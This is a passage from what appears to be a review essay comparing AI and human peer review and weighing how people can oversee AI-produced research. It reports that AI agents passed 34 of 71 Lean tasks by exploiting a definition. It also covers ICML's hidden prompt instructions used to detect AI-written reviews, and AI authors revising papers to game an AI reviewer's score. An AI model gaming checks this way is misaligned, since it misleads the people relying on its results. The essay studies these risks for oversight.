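| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer (13.8% of the time for GPT-5.2, compared with 7.7% for the human). But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often important, so GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human on the combined measure. The other two AI reviewers' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the best human's.

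The AI reviewers' instructions may explain some of their advantage. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers averaged nearly nine. A reviewer limited to five criticisms will leave out typos, which raises the average significance of the criticisms, although Kim, Yoon and colleagues consider the limit a handicap. The AI reviewers also had to support every claim with quotations, which would help their scores for evidence and probably let the scientists tell which criticisms came from AI.

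The scientists did not always agree with one another either. Two of them rated each criticism of 27 papers, and they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time. They considered most criticisms correct, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. Another statistic, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, was 0.82. They gave the same significance rating only 59.9% of the time.

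The scientists' most common complaint, in 54 of 260 comments about weaknesses, was that an AI reviewer lacked knowledge of the field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing the details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. A specialist replied that CERN keeps this material internally and does not expect authors to release it. Someone deciding whether to rely on AI-produced research might well want that criticism, because no large collaboration has checked such research internally.

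In another 37 comments, scientists noted that an AI reviewer had called something missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air pollution study for not correcting for a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. Scientists praised the AI reviewers most often for checking statistics and methods, and in 28 comments for reading the code, which one scientist admitted to rarely doing because it takes too long.

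### What the AI reviewers added and repeated

Kim, Yoon and colleagues counted two criticisms as the same if they made the same point about the same part of a paper. They used GPT-5.4 to compare the criticisms and corrected the totals for its error rate. No human reviewer had made about 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms. Of these, 82% were correct and 48% passed all three tests. For the criticisms that human reviewers had also made, the figures were 84% and 55%. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, so a typical review contained about one point that no human reviewer had raised, and about one review in two contained such a point that also passed all three tests.

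AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did. When the researchers paired every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another, 21% of the pairs matched when both reviewers were AIs and 3% matched when both were human.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because longer lists of criticisms produce more pairs that do not match. If two reviewers each make four criticisms and share two of them, 2 of the 16 pairs match, or 12.5%. If they each make eight and share four, 4 of the 64 pairs match, or 6%. In both cases they share half their criticisms. The human reviews were about twice as long, so the real gap is probably closer to threefold than sixfold. The human figure is also uncertain, because GPT-5.4 wrongly matched about 3% of unrelated pairs, nearly as large a share as the true matches.

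One AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms in a human review, about the same as another human reviewer (26%). Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, compared with the 61% expected if each had raised 27% independently. The three commented on the same part of the paper for 83% of the human criticisms, but often raised a different problem.

A panel would therefore stay almost as varied if an AI reviewer replaced one human reviewer, but not if AI reviewers replaced all of them. This is the main reason Kim, Yoon and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers rather than replace them.

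### A comparison of whole reviews

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared complete reviews. They used 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026, from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before journal submission. The human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated them as high or very high quality.

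Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and without tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was chosen both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

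*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human review in every pair when it could not read the manuscript, and in at least 132 of 134 pairs when it could. The AI reviews contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviews' rate. They kept their advantage when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length or had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

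Three former journal editors also judged ten of the pairs without knowing that either review came from an AI system, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The other four votes could give the human review a majority on at most two pairs, so the AI review won at least eight of the ten. If the editors had no preference, the AI reviews would win eight or more pairs about 5% of the time. The editors' choices support GPT-5.5's verdict, but the sample is small.

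Erz (2026) collects several objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. Almost all the papers were quantitative, the editors were apparently not specialists in the papers' subjects, and a language model drew up the areas on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews. The last objection matters less for the overall ranking, which GPT-5.5 made separately. Erz considers language models excellent reviewers and uses them on his own drafts.

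King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, or what would happen if a whole field switched to AI reviewing. The reviews were meant to help authors revise, so the comparison does not show whether AI reviewers are better at deciding which papers to accept. No one knew in advance what was wrong with the papers, so a review could be judged better even if it missed the most serious error.

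### Why the conclusions differ

The two studies seem to contradict each other most directly on correctness. In one, AI reviewers' error rates were nearly double the best human reviewer's, or higher. In the other, AI reviewers were wrong a third as often as people.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of human reviewer. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared the AI reviewers with the best of up to three human reviewers. The scientists picked the best one after reading all the reviews. The worst human reviewers were wrong 20.9% of the time, slightly more often than any of the AI reviewers. King and Worthington had only one human review for most papers, so they could not pick the best of several.

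They also checked each claim against the manuscript, which would not reveal whether a reviewer was ignorant of the field's customs. The particle physics criticism would pass such a check because the details were missing from the paper, and only a specialist would know that this was normal. GPT-5.5 might have the same gap in knowledge as the model it was judging, even though different companies made them.

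Claude Opus 4.8 was also newer than the models in the earlier study, but it is unclear how much this mattered. Kim, Yoon and colleagues used their ratings to build an automatic benchmark that scores AI reviewers higher for making useful criticisms and for covering those that people made. They did not test Opus 4.8, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.9.

The two studies' conclusions are compatible even if both are right about the quality of individual reviews. One AI review can be better than one human review, while three AI reviews can be worse than a mix of human and AI reviews because the AI reviews repeat one another. King and Worthington did not compare panels of reviewers.

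Other results also depend on the model and the judge. King and Worthington cite a comparison of reviews for 119 articles in BMJ Open, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another comparison, of reviews for 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

### AI reviews at working conferences

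AAAI's 2026 pilot is the largest test of AI reviews on real submissions. The system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. Its reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and every paper still had human reviewers.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews were rated better on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. Human reviews were rated better on the other three, with less emphasis on minor issues, fewer technical errors of their own and fewer unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 47% said the AI review had raised concerns that a person would have struggled to find, and 49% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught.

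These are opinions from people who chose to respond. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they favoured AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors had a reason to resent the human reviews, whose scores could get their papers rejected. Respondents also credited the AI reviews with finding technical errors, but the survey could not establish whether those errors were real.

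In 2025, ICLR instead used AI to comment on reviewers' work. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly assigned papers to have all, half or none of their reviews checked by a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system generated suggestions for making vague criticisms more specific and rewording unprofessional remarks. It also flagged passages in the paper that might already answer a reviewer's question, which could prevent some false alarms.

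Of the reviewers who received the AI feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. In a blind comparison, researchers found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. On average, reviews selected for feedback grew by only 14 words more than the others. The system could not add new criticisms, so the trial shows that AI can improve how reviewers express their objections, but not that it helps them find more errors.

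In 2026, ICML tested two policies on reviewers' use of AI, as Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. One banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to assess a paper or draft a review. The organisers randomly assigned the ban to a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted the permissive policy. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the rest, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

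In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. The organisers had placed hidden instructions in the papers under the ban to make a language model insert telltale phrases into its output, but this caught only about 1.5% of the reviews. A conference therefore cannot assume that a ban gives it purely human reviews.

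Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a policy that banned AI use or one that permitted it, then compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. Average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). However, the trial could have missed an effect of AI use on scores, because reviewers' behaviour differed less between the two policies than intended. A detector classified 48% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. If the policy changed only those 13% of reviews, the interval allows an average change of up to about half a point in their scores (0.071/0.13).

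The true limit is probably lower, because detectors miss reviewers who used AI only to understand the paper. In the survey, the share of reviewers who reported using AI was 69 percentage points higher under the permissive policy, which would reduce the limit to about a tenth of a point. Reviewers were not allowed to use AI to judge the paper, so the result does not show how AI judgments would affect decisions.

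### Agreement and shared errors

The language models in *APRES* agreed with each other more closely than the NeurIPS committees did, so AI reviewers might make conference decisions less arbitrary. However, the overlap among AI reviewers suggests that some of this agreement comes from detecting and missing the same things.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026 and had AI agents write new reviews of 60 of the papers. They found that the AI reviews lacked the variety of perspectives in the human ones, which they call a "hivemind effect". An area chair who reads three similar human reviews can reasonably take the agreement as evidence, but three similar AI reviews may contain little more information than one.

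Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a December 2026 study in which Wei and colleagues tested eight models from different families on 1,404 conference submissions. The models' combined ratings matched independent human ratings about as well as the combined ratings of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers did.

Suppose that each model is as accurate as one human reviewer, that human reviewers' errors are independent, and that any two models' errors have a correlation of r. Averaging n models is then worth

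n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

human reviewers. For eight models to be worth 2.4 to 3 people, r must be between 0.24 and 0.33. As n grows, the value approaches 1/r, so no number of such models would be worth more than about three or four people. If each model is better than one person, the correlation must be higher still. "Error" here means any departure from the human ratings, including cases where the models were right and the people wrong.

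The eight reviews combined also missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Similarly, discussion increased agreement within the grant panels without making them more consistent with other panels.

Wei and colleagues then asked nine models to decide whether to accept papers on the basis of existing reviews. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews and on 5.8% when given human reviews. The conference had made its decisions using those same human reviews, so the difference does not show that the AI reviews were worse. Even a unanimous verdict can be weak evidence that a decision is right, because the nine models read the same AI reviews and a mistake in those reviews could mislead all of them.

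The same model can give a paper different scores on different runs. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland study in which AI systems wrote nearly 14,000 reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers.

Two runs would agree more often than all ten do. For each paper without ten identical scores, at least one run gave a different score, so at most 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs matched, or 80%. Two runs would therefore agree on between 57% and 91% of all papers. Averaging several runs can reduce this randomness, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

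Different models can also disagree sharply about how strict to be. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all 200. Across all four models, 605 of the 800 reviews recommended major revision or rejection, so the other two models must have averaged 92.5%. A model that makes the same recommendation for every article does not help anyone choose between them.

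Published articles can still have serious faults, so not all these recommendations were wrong. But a conference that switched models could change its acceptance rate drastically even if both models flagged the same problems. As with human reviewers, differences in strictness are much easier to correct than shared mistakes.

### When one model family writes and reviews

Shared mistakes matter most when the author and the reviewer come from the same model family. In some automated research systems, the AI author already checks its own draft before anyone else sees it. It will fix the errors it can recognise, so those that remain will mostly be of the kinds it tends to miss.

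In the earlier example, a draft has 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and a model has a 53% chance of catching each easy error and a 5% chance of catching each hard one. After the model's own check, about 24 easy errors and 47 hard ones remain. A second review with the same chances would catch only about 21% of the remaining errors, compared with 29% in the first review. A reviewer whose weaknesses were unrelated to the model's would still catch 29%.

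Even the 21% figure depends on the model having a fresh chance of noticing each error on the second reading. When Litvak ran the same model three times on papers with planted errors, the extra runs found nothing new. If the author's own model reviewed the paper a second time and found no errors, that would then be almost no evidence that the paper is sound, even if the model had done very well on a test of planted errors in human papers.

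An AI reviewer may also give higher scores to papers written by its own model, regardless of their quality. Kim, Yoon and colleagues note that language models acting as judges are known to favour their own output. Hiding the author's identity might not help, since the model could be responding to writing style. Rewriting papers in another style before review, as King and Worthington did with the human reviews, would test whether it is.

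An AI author can also revise a paper until an AI reviewer gives it a high score. In *APRES*, one model scores a paper, another rewrites it, and the system keeps revising the highest-scoring version. The rewriting model has instructions to change the presentation but not the results. Human experts preferred the revised papers to the originals 79% of the time. Such revision helps an author with sound results, but it could make a flawed paper just as appealing. The reviewer's score would also no longer be an independent check.

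Choosing a reviewer from another company reduces but does not eliminate these risks, because the eight models in the study by Wei and colleagues came from different families and still failed to mention many of the same weaknesses. Human reviewers may not be independent of the AI author either. Baumann, Pei and colleagues used labels from an AI-text detector that classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated. If those reviews were spread at random, about a fifth of papers with four reviews would have had at least two such reviews.

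## AI-written papers under human review

Almost all the reviewers described so far, human or AI, were judging research by people. A few groups have also had human experts review AI-produced research. The numbers are small and some of the systems are already out of date, but the cases show what the experts caught, what they missed and how much they left unread.

### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

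The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers, carries out a machine learning project from the first idea to the finished paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system proposes ideas and searches the literature to see whether they are new. It then writes each experiment as a program and runs it. If the program crashes, the system records the error and may try to repair it. If the program runs, a model that can read images checks the graphs. The system builds further experiments on the most promising versions, forming a tree of experiments.

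The system experiments in four stages: it gets a basic version of the method working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and removes parts of the method to see what each contributes. It repeats the best experiments with different random starting points, and a language model writes the paper.

The group submitted three of these papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomes negative results. People picked three of about 40 ideas the system had generated, ran the system several times on each, and kept the best paper from each set. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text. Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready. Because people selected the papers, the experiment could show that the system can write an acceptable paper, but not how often it does.

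The workshop received 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists the scores.

| Subject of the paper | Reviewers' scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A training method meant to help networks handle new combinations of familiar parts | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Detecting crop pests | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
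| Effect of wrong labels on a model's confidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

The first paper ranked in the top 45% of submissions. The group had agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that passed, so the organisers never made a final decision on it. Sakana AI acknowledged in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers could in theory have rejected it. Yamada, Lange and colleagues later reported in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) that the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

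The paper reported that the training method did not help. When its makers examined the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the network's training and test data. If this means that 57% of the test items had also appeared in training, only 43% of the test measured how well the network handled new items. A method that raised accuracy on new items by ten percentage points, and did nothing for the others, would have raised the measured accuracy by only 4.3 points. The overlap could therefore have hidden a benefit of the method.

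The makers found other faults that were visible in the paper itself. One caption described a graph incorrectly, and another graph contradicted the text. The paper credited the LSTM, a well-known type of network, to a 2016 textbook instead of its 1997 inventors. It also described its method unclearly, so readers might think the method acted on the network's internal state rather than on the representation of the input.

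One of the two published reviews makes that mistake, summarising the method as acting on the internal state. That reviewer gave the paper a 7 with a confidence of 4. The other gave it a 6 with a confidence of 2, which on the workshop's form means that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. Neither mentioned the overlap, the caption or the contradictory graph. Both asked for broader experiments, which is sensible advice but can be given without checking the existing ones.

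Passing this review is weak evidence that a paper is sound. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If it had picked 70% at random, the chance of accepting at least one of the three AI-written papers would have been 97%. Still, reviewers who did not know the author rated one of them above more than half of the submissions, so it could pass as an ordinary workshop contribution. The AI system's makers considered that paper a borderline acceptance for the workshop and thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

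Yamada and colleagues also report that the system's papers improve with each generation of language models. However, they judged the papers with their own AI reviewer, which would have accepted 52% of a sample of papers that ICLR rejected in 2025.

Human verdicts on newer systems are mixed. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that nine human reviewers scored 33 papers by ScientistTwo, whose rebuttal agent runs further experiments, and judged them on a par with accepted conference papers. In another study they cite, an agent that used the same language model as ScientistTwo, Claude Opus 4.8, worked on open problems for six days, and experts rejected both of its papers. ScientistTwo's builders ran its evaluation themselves, and its tasks came with data and a scoring program, which make progress much easier to recognise.

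### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required authors to give an AI system the main role in each paper. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the conference received 315 submissions and that the organisers rejected 62 as incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. A human expert reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

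The three models differed greatly in strictness. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. The organisers averaged the three scores for each paper, so a paper with a 3 from both GPT-5 and Claude would still reach a human expert if Gemini gave it a 6.

The experts scored the 79 finalists much lower than Gemini did. Gemini's scores differed from theirs by an average of 2.73 points, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5 and 1.09 for Claude. Gemini's average can't exceed 6, so if it scored nearly every finalist higher than the expert did, the experts' average was at most about 3.3. The AI reviewers' average for the same papers was at least 4. Some drop is normal, because papers selected for high scores from one group of reviewers usually score lower with another.

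Gemini's review described one paper, on generating human-like text, as "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the positive results. The AI reviewers did catch some plain inconsistencies. One flagged a statistic that was 0.0148 in a paper's text and 0.005 in its table, and all three flagged a mismatch between another paper's abstract and its contents.

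A program also searched the web for every cited work and found matches for all the references in only 111 of the 253 papers (44%). Such programs flag some genuine references, as ICLR's chairs discovered, so probably fewer than 56% of the papers had invented references. But some authors reported that many of their AI systems' references were invented or barely relevant.

Authors also stated how much of the work AI had done. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues infer that better papers tended to involve people more, but the evidence for this is thin. The percentages imply that about 7 of the 59 papers in the 95% group were accepted, or 12%, compared with about 21% of the rest, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. Papers in which AI did at least half the work at every stage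 made up almost the same share of submissions (56.7%) as of accepted papers (55.3%).

No human expert reviewed the 174 papers below the cut-off, so the conference provides some evidence of how often AI reviewers pass weak papers but none of how often they reject good ones.

### More results than people can read

Agents4Science needed only 79 human reviews, but a single AI system can now produce more papers than that in less than two weeks. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) studied FARS, a system that wrote over 166 papers in 417 hours, about one every two and a half hours. They built a tool that groups the papers by topic and recurring weakness so that people can choose which to read. The tool relies on reviews and scores from an AI reviewer and does not check the papers' claims. The scores alone don't help much with choosing, because 76% of the first 103 papers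 scored between 5 and 6.

Gusev and Bernal Neira's warning about losing the author's own check came from an experiment they ran. They gave groups of AI agents scientific papers, software, and a subject, which could be one narrow topic or a whole field. They told the agents to produce original, correct results and not to stop, but supplied no scientific ideas. Most of the agents used GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, through subscriptions that cost $800 a month in total.

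Within a few weeks, the agents had produced enough material for 45 papers on optimisation and physical science, and had written complete drafts of 22. They also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments in catalysis, which nobody has carried out.

The agents did most of the checking. An agent with no memory of the work, sometimes running on a different company's model, had to review every result. Agents also reran calculations, searched for earlier versions of the same result, and wrote formal proofs of some claims. These checks found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of, before any person had looked at the results.

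One of these errors was serious. The agents had written a program that computes limits on the solutions of optimisation problems and produces certificates that a second program can check. They first reported certified limits for 269 of 289 test problems. A later agent found that the second program had been accepting invalid steps, and only 188 of the 269 results passed a recheck. After repairs, a new run certified limits for 203 problems. None of the withdrawn limits turned out to be false, but their certificates did not prove them. The agents deserve credit for finding the fault, but 81 faulty certificates had already passed their earlier checks.

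Gusev and Bernal Neira have reviewed only part of the output themselves, and found no major scientific error in that part. What we can infer about the rest depends on how many papers they checked, how they chose them and how good they are at spotting errors. Suppose they checked ten papers chosen at random and would have noticed any major error. If 26% of all the papers had such an error, they would have had only a 5% chance of finding none (0.74¹⁰), so finding none would make a rate above 26% unlikely.

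| Randomly chosen papers checked, with no error found | Upper limit on the share of flawed papers if checkers notice every flawed paper | Upper limit if they notice 30% of flawed papers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | No limit |
| 10 | 26% | 86% |
| 20 | 14% | 46% |
| 30 | 10% | 32% |

The last column uses roughly the rate at which the BMJ's reviewers found each planted major error. Two specialists who take their time should find a larger share of errors, but probably not all of them.

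The calculation also assumes the papers were chosen at random. Optimisation is Gusev and Bernal Neira's own field, while the physical science topics are closer to their colleagues' work. If they mostly read the optimisation papers, finding no problems there would be weak evidence that the thermodynamics is sound. Their findings are a good reason to take the unread papers seriously and check them, but not to rely on any particular one.

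By one estimate, a full review would take one person 159 working days, at three days for each of the 45 papers and eight programmes, and three days is probably too few. Three conference reviewers who each spent two hours on every item would need only 318 hours in total, or about 40 working days, but reviewers working at that pace miss most errors.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, reviewers can avoid much of this reading. A person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Fluent prose and confident replies do not affect this check, so it removes the danger that an author will persuade a reviewer to accept an invalid argument.

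On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper in which an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator is a rule that moves the points of such a space while preserving addition and scaling, and never stretches a distance by more than a fixed factor. A subspace is invariant if the operator keeps all of its points inside it.

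On a complex vector space of finite dimension two or more, every operator has an invariant subspace besides the zero subspace and the whole space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has such a subspace that is also closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without one.

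The mathematician Enflo had recently presented a proof of the opposite, that every such operator has an invariant subspace, in *On the Invariant Subspace Problem in Hilbert Spaces* (2023). Experts had needed several years to review his earlier and much longer proof about a wider class of spaces. If both Claude's proof and Enflo's 2023 proof were available only in ordinary prose, a reader would have to work through both to decide between them. Because a computer has checked Claude's proof, the reader can conclude that Enflo's 2023 argument contains an error without finding it.

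The day after the announcement, Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the machine check had succeeded and that it was now the scientific community's turn. One remaining task was to confirm that the computer had checked the right thing. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how an outside group rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checking programs. The group confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders, which are commands that tell Lean to assume a step without proof.

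Using several programs protects against faults in any one of them. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus, very short proof of that theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and the audit used a later version.

The auditors also expanded every definition in the formal statement to confirm that it was about Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians already had counterexamples in some Banach spaces, a wider class where angles need not be defined. If the formal statement had required only a Banach space, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of a result that was decades old.

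Formal statements often don't match the intended claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a theorem in the theory of gases that was meant to cover a class of functions. The formal definition allowed only the zero function, which made the theorem true but trivial. Lean accepted it, and a human reviewer noticed the problem. They also cite a group of AI agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by exploiting a definition instead of proving the intended result. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, which exposes placeholders but not misleading definitions. Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet compared their own agents' Lean statements with the claims in the drafts.

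Comparing the formal statement with the claim is still far less work than checking the proof, and a computer can sometimes help. When Anthropic had AI agents formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that their statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. This check is possible only when someone has already written the correct statement. A new theorem in a specialised field may need new definitions, and an expert has to read those.

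Someone must also judge whether a result matters. This was easy for the invariant subspace problem, because mathematicians had cared about the answer long before Claude found it. Many of the results in the 45 papers answer questions that the agents chose themselves, so correctness alone would not make them useful. Even a famous result can leave people unsatisfied. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, covers an AI system's solution to a problem open since 1939. Mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, but Roytburg asks how much a solution is worth if people cannot understand how the AI found it. Verification is enough for someone who only needs to rely on the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the idea elsewhere still has to study the proof.

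Rerunning an experiment's code is a much weaker check. Rerunning the code for The AI Scientist's paper would have reproduced both the results and the overlap between training and test data.

### Correct answers marked wrong

People can also fail at oversight by rejecting correct work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations that experts in each area had supplied and solved. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and run programs, solved 49 of them.

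Astra seemed to do worse at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, the experts' own solutions to those problems turned out to contain subtle errors. Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution in every one of these cases.

The experts are less likely to have simply given way to the AI system than reviewers are to give way to a confident rebuttal, because each problem had a definite answer that is hard to guess, and the experts found errors in their own work. But this kind of recheck finds errors only where the expert and the AI system disagree. If both had copied the same mistake from an earlier paper, the answer would have stayed marked as correct.

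As AI systems improve, a larger share of such disagreements will be the grader's fault. Suppose that 6% of the experts' solutions are wrong, and that a wrong solution never matches a wrong answer from the AI system. If the system gets 30% of the problems wrong, the two will disagree on about 34% of them, and the system will be right in about an eighth of those cases. If it gets only 2% wrong, they will disagree on about 8%, and the system will be right in three-quarters of those cases. The experts are equally accurate in both scenarios, but their verdict of "wrong" is much less reliable in the second.

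Ansari, Sun and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). Physicists examined AI answers that had been marked wrong on six widely used physics tests. On the three tests that draw on public exercises and exams, they attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to the test or its grading, and four to the AI system. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the physicists removed flawed questions and corrected the grading.

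These corrections are somewhat one-sided. On four of the six tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, so they could find correct answers the graders had rejected but were unlikely to find wrong answers the graders had accepted. The scores before and after the corrections also cover different sets of questions.

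A mistaken rejection is unusually easy to discover when the work under review is a physics problem with a single answer. When a conference turns down a paper, nobody normally checks whether the reviewers were wrong, and some reviewers now refuse AI-written papers without reading them in full. In *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, Hullman and Siddiq (2026) invite reviewers to decline any paper whose prose seems to come mostly from AI. They argue that reviewers normally assume authors chose their claims deliberately and can defend them, and that AI-written prose weakens this assumption. They do not treat such prose as evidence that a paper is wrong, and they accept that it is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were. The policy is a reasonable way for volunteers to ration their time, but it would turn away correct AI-written papers as readily as flawed ones.

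## Designing human oversight of AI-produced research

Volunteer reviewers can turn away AI-written papers, but people who want to use AI-produced research have to decide which results to trust. Most of the experiments described so far were not designed to inform that decision. They differ in whether anyone knew which work was correct and whether the author could answer criticism, and both differences affect how much we can learn from them about AI authors.

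| Evidence | What it measured | Did anyone know the truth? | Could the author reply? | How far it carries over to AI authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate review at NeurIPS | Whether two committees make the same decision | No | Yes | Missed flaws carry over, but disagreement about limited places does not |
| Planted errors at the BMJ | Share of known errors that reviewers report | Yes | No | Reviewers' limits carry over, but AI systems may make different errors |
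| Score changes at ICLR | Scores before and after rebuttals | No | Yes | Partly, since an AI author can answer every objection at little cost |
| Anchoring trial | Whether reviewers respond to a correction | The researchers invented the result | Only through a staged correction | No evidence about false replies |
| RLHF experiment with human evaluators | How often people approve wrong answers | Yes | The model argued its case once | Directly, but the evaluators were not expert reviewers and the training had faults |
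| Debates between AI systems | Judges' accuracy after hearing both sides | Yes | Yes, against an opponent | Well for questions with two possible answers, less clearly for whole papers |
| AI reviewers and planted errors | Detection rates and false alarms | Yes | No | People wrote the papers, so a model may do worse on its own work |
| AI-written papers at a workshop and at Agents4Science | Reviewers' opinions of the papers | Only in part, and afterwards | Not tested | Directly, but the papers were few and the systems are now old |
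| Machine-checked proofs | Whether a proof follows from the axioms | Yes, for the formal statement | A reply makes no difference | Fully, if the formal statement matches the claim |

None of these cases combines an AI author, expert reviewers, known errors and a chance to reply, so an organisation that relies on AI-produced research has to measure how well its own reviewers do.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

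People disagree about whether human oversight of AI-produced research can work at all. Much of the argument concerns alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argued that AI systems could do most of this research while people evaluate it, because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. For example, many mathematical puzzles are hard to solve but their solutions are quick to check, and spectators who could never play professional football can still tell who is winning.

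One of Leike's examples was NeurIPS. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours in total to review, yet committees in 2021 agreed on 77% of decisions overall and 94% of decisions about orals and spotlights. The 77% figure supports his argument to some extent, since random decisions would have agreed 65% of the time. But the 94% figure doesn't support it, because each committee chose only about 3% of papers for orals or spotlights, and two committees choosing that many at random would also have agreed on about 94%.

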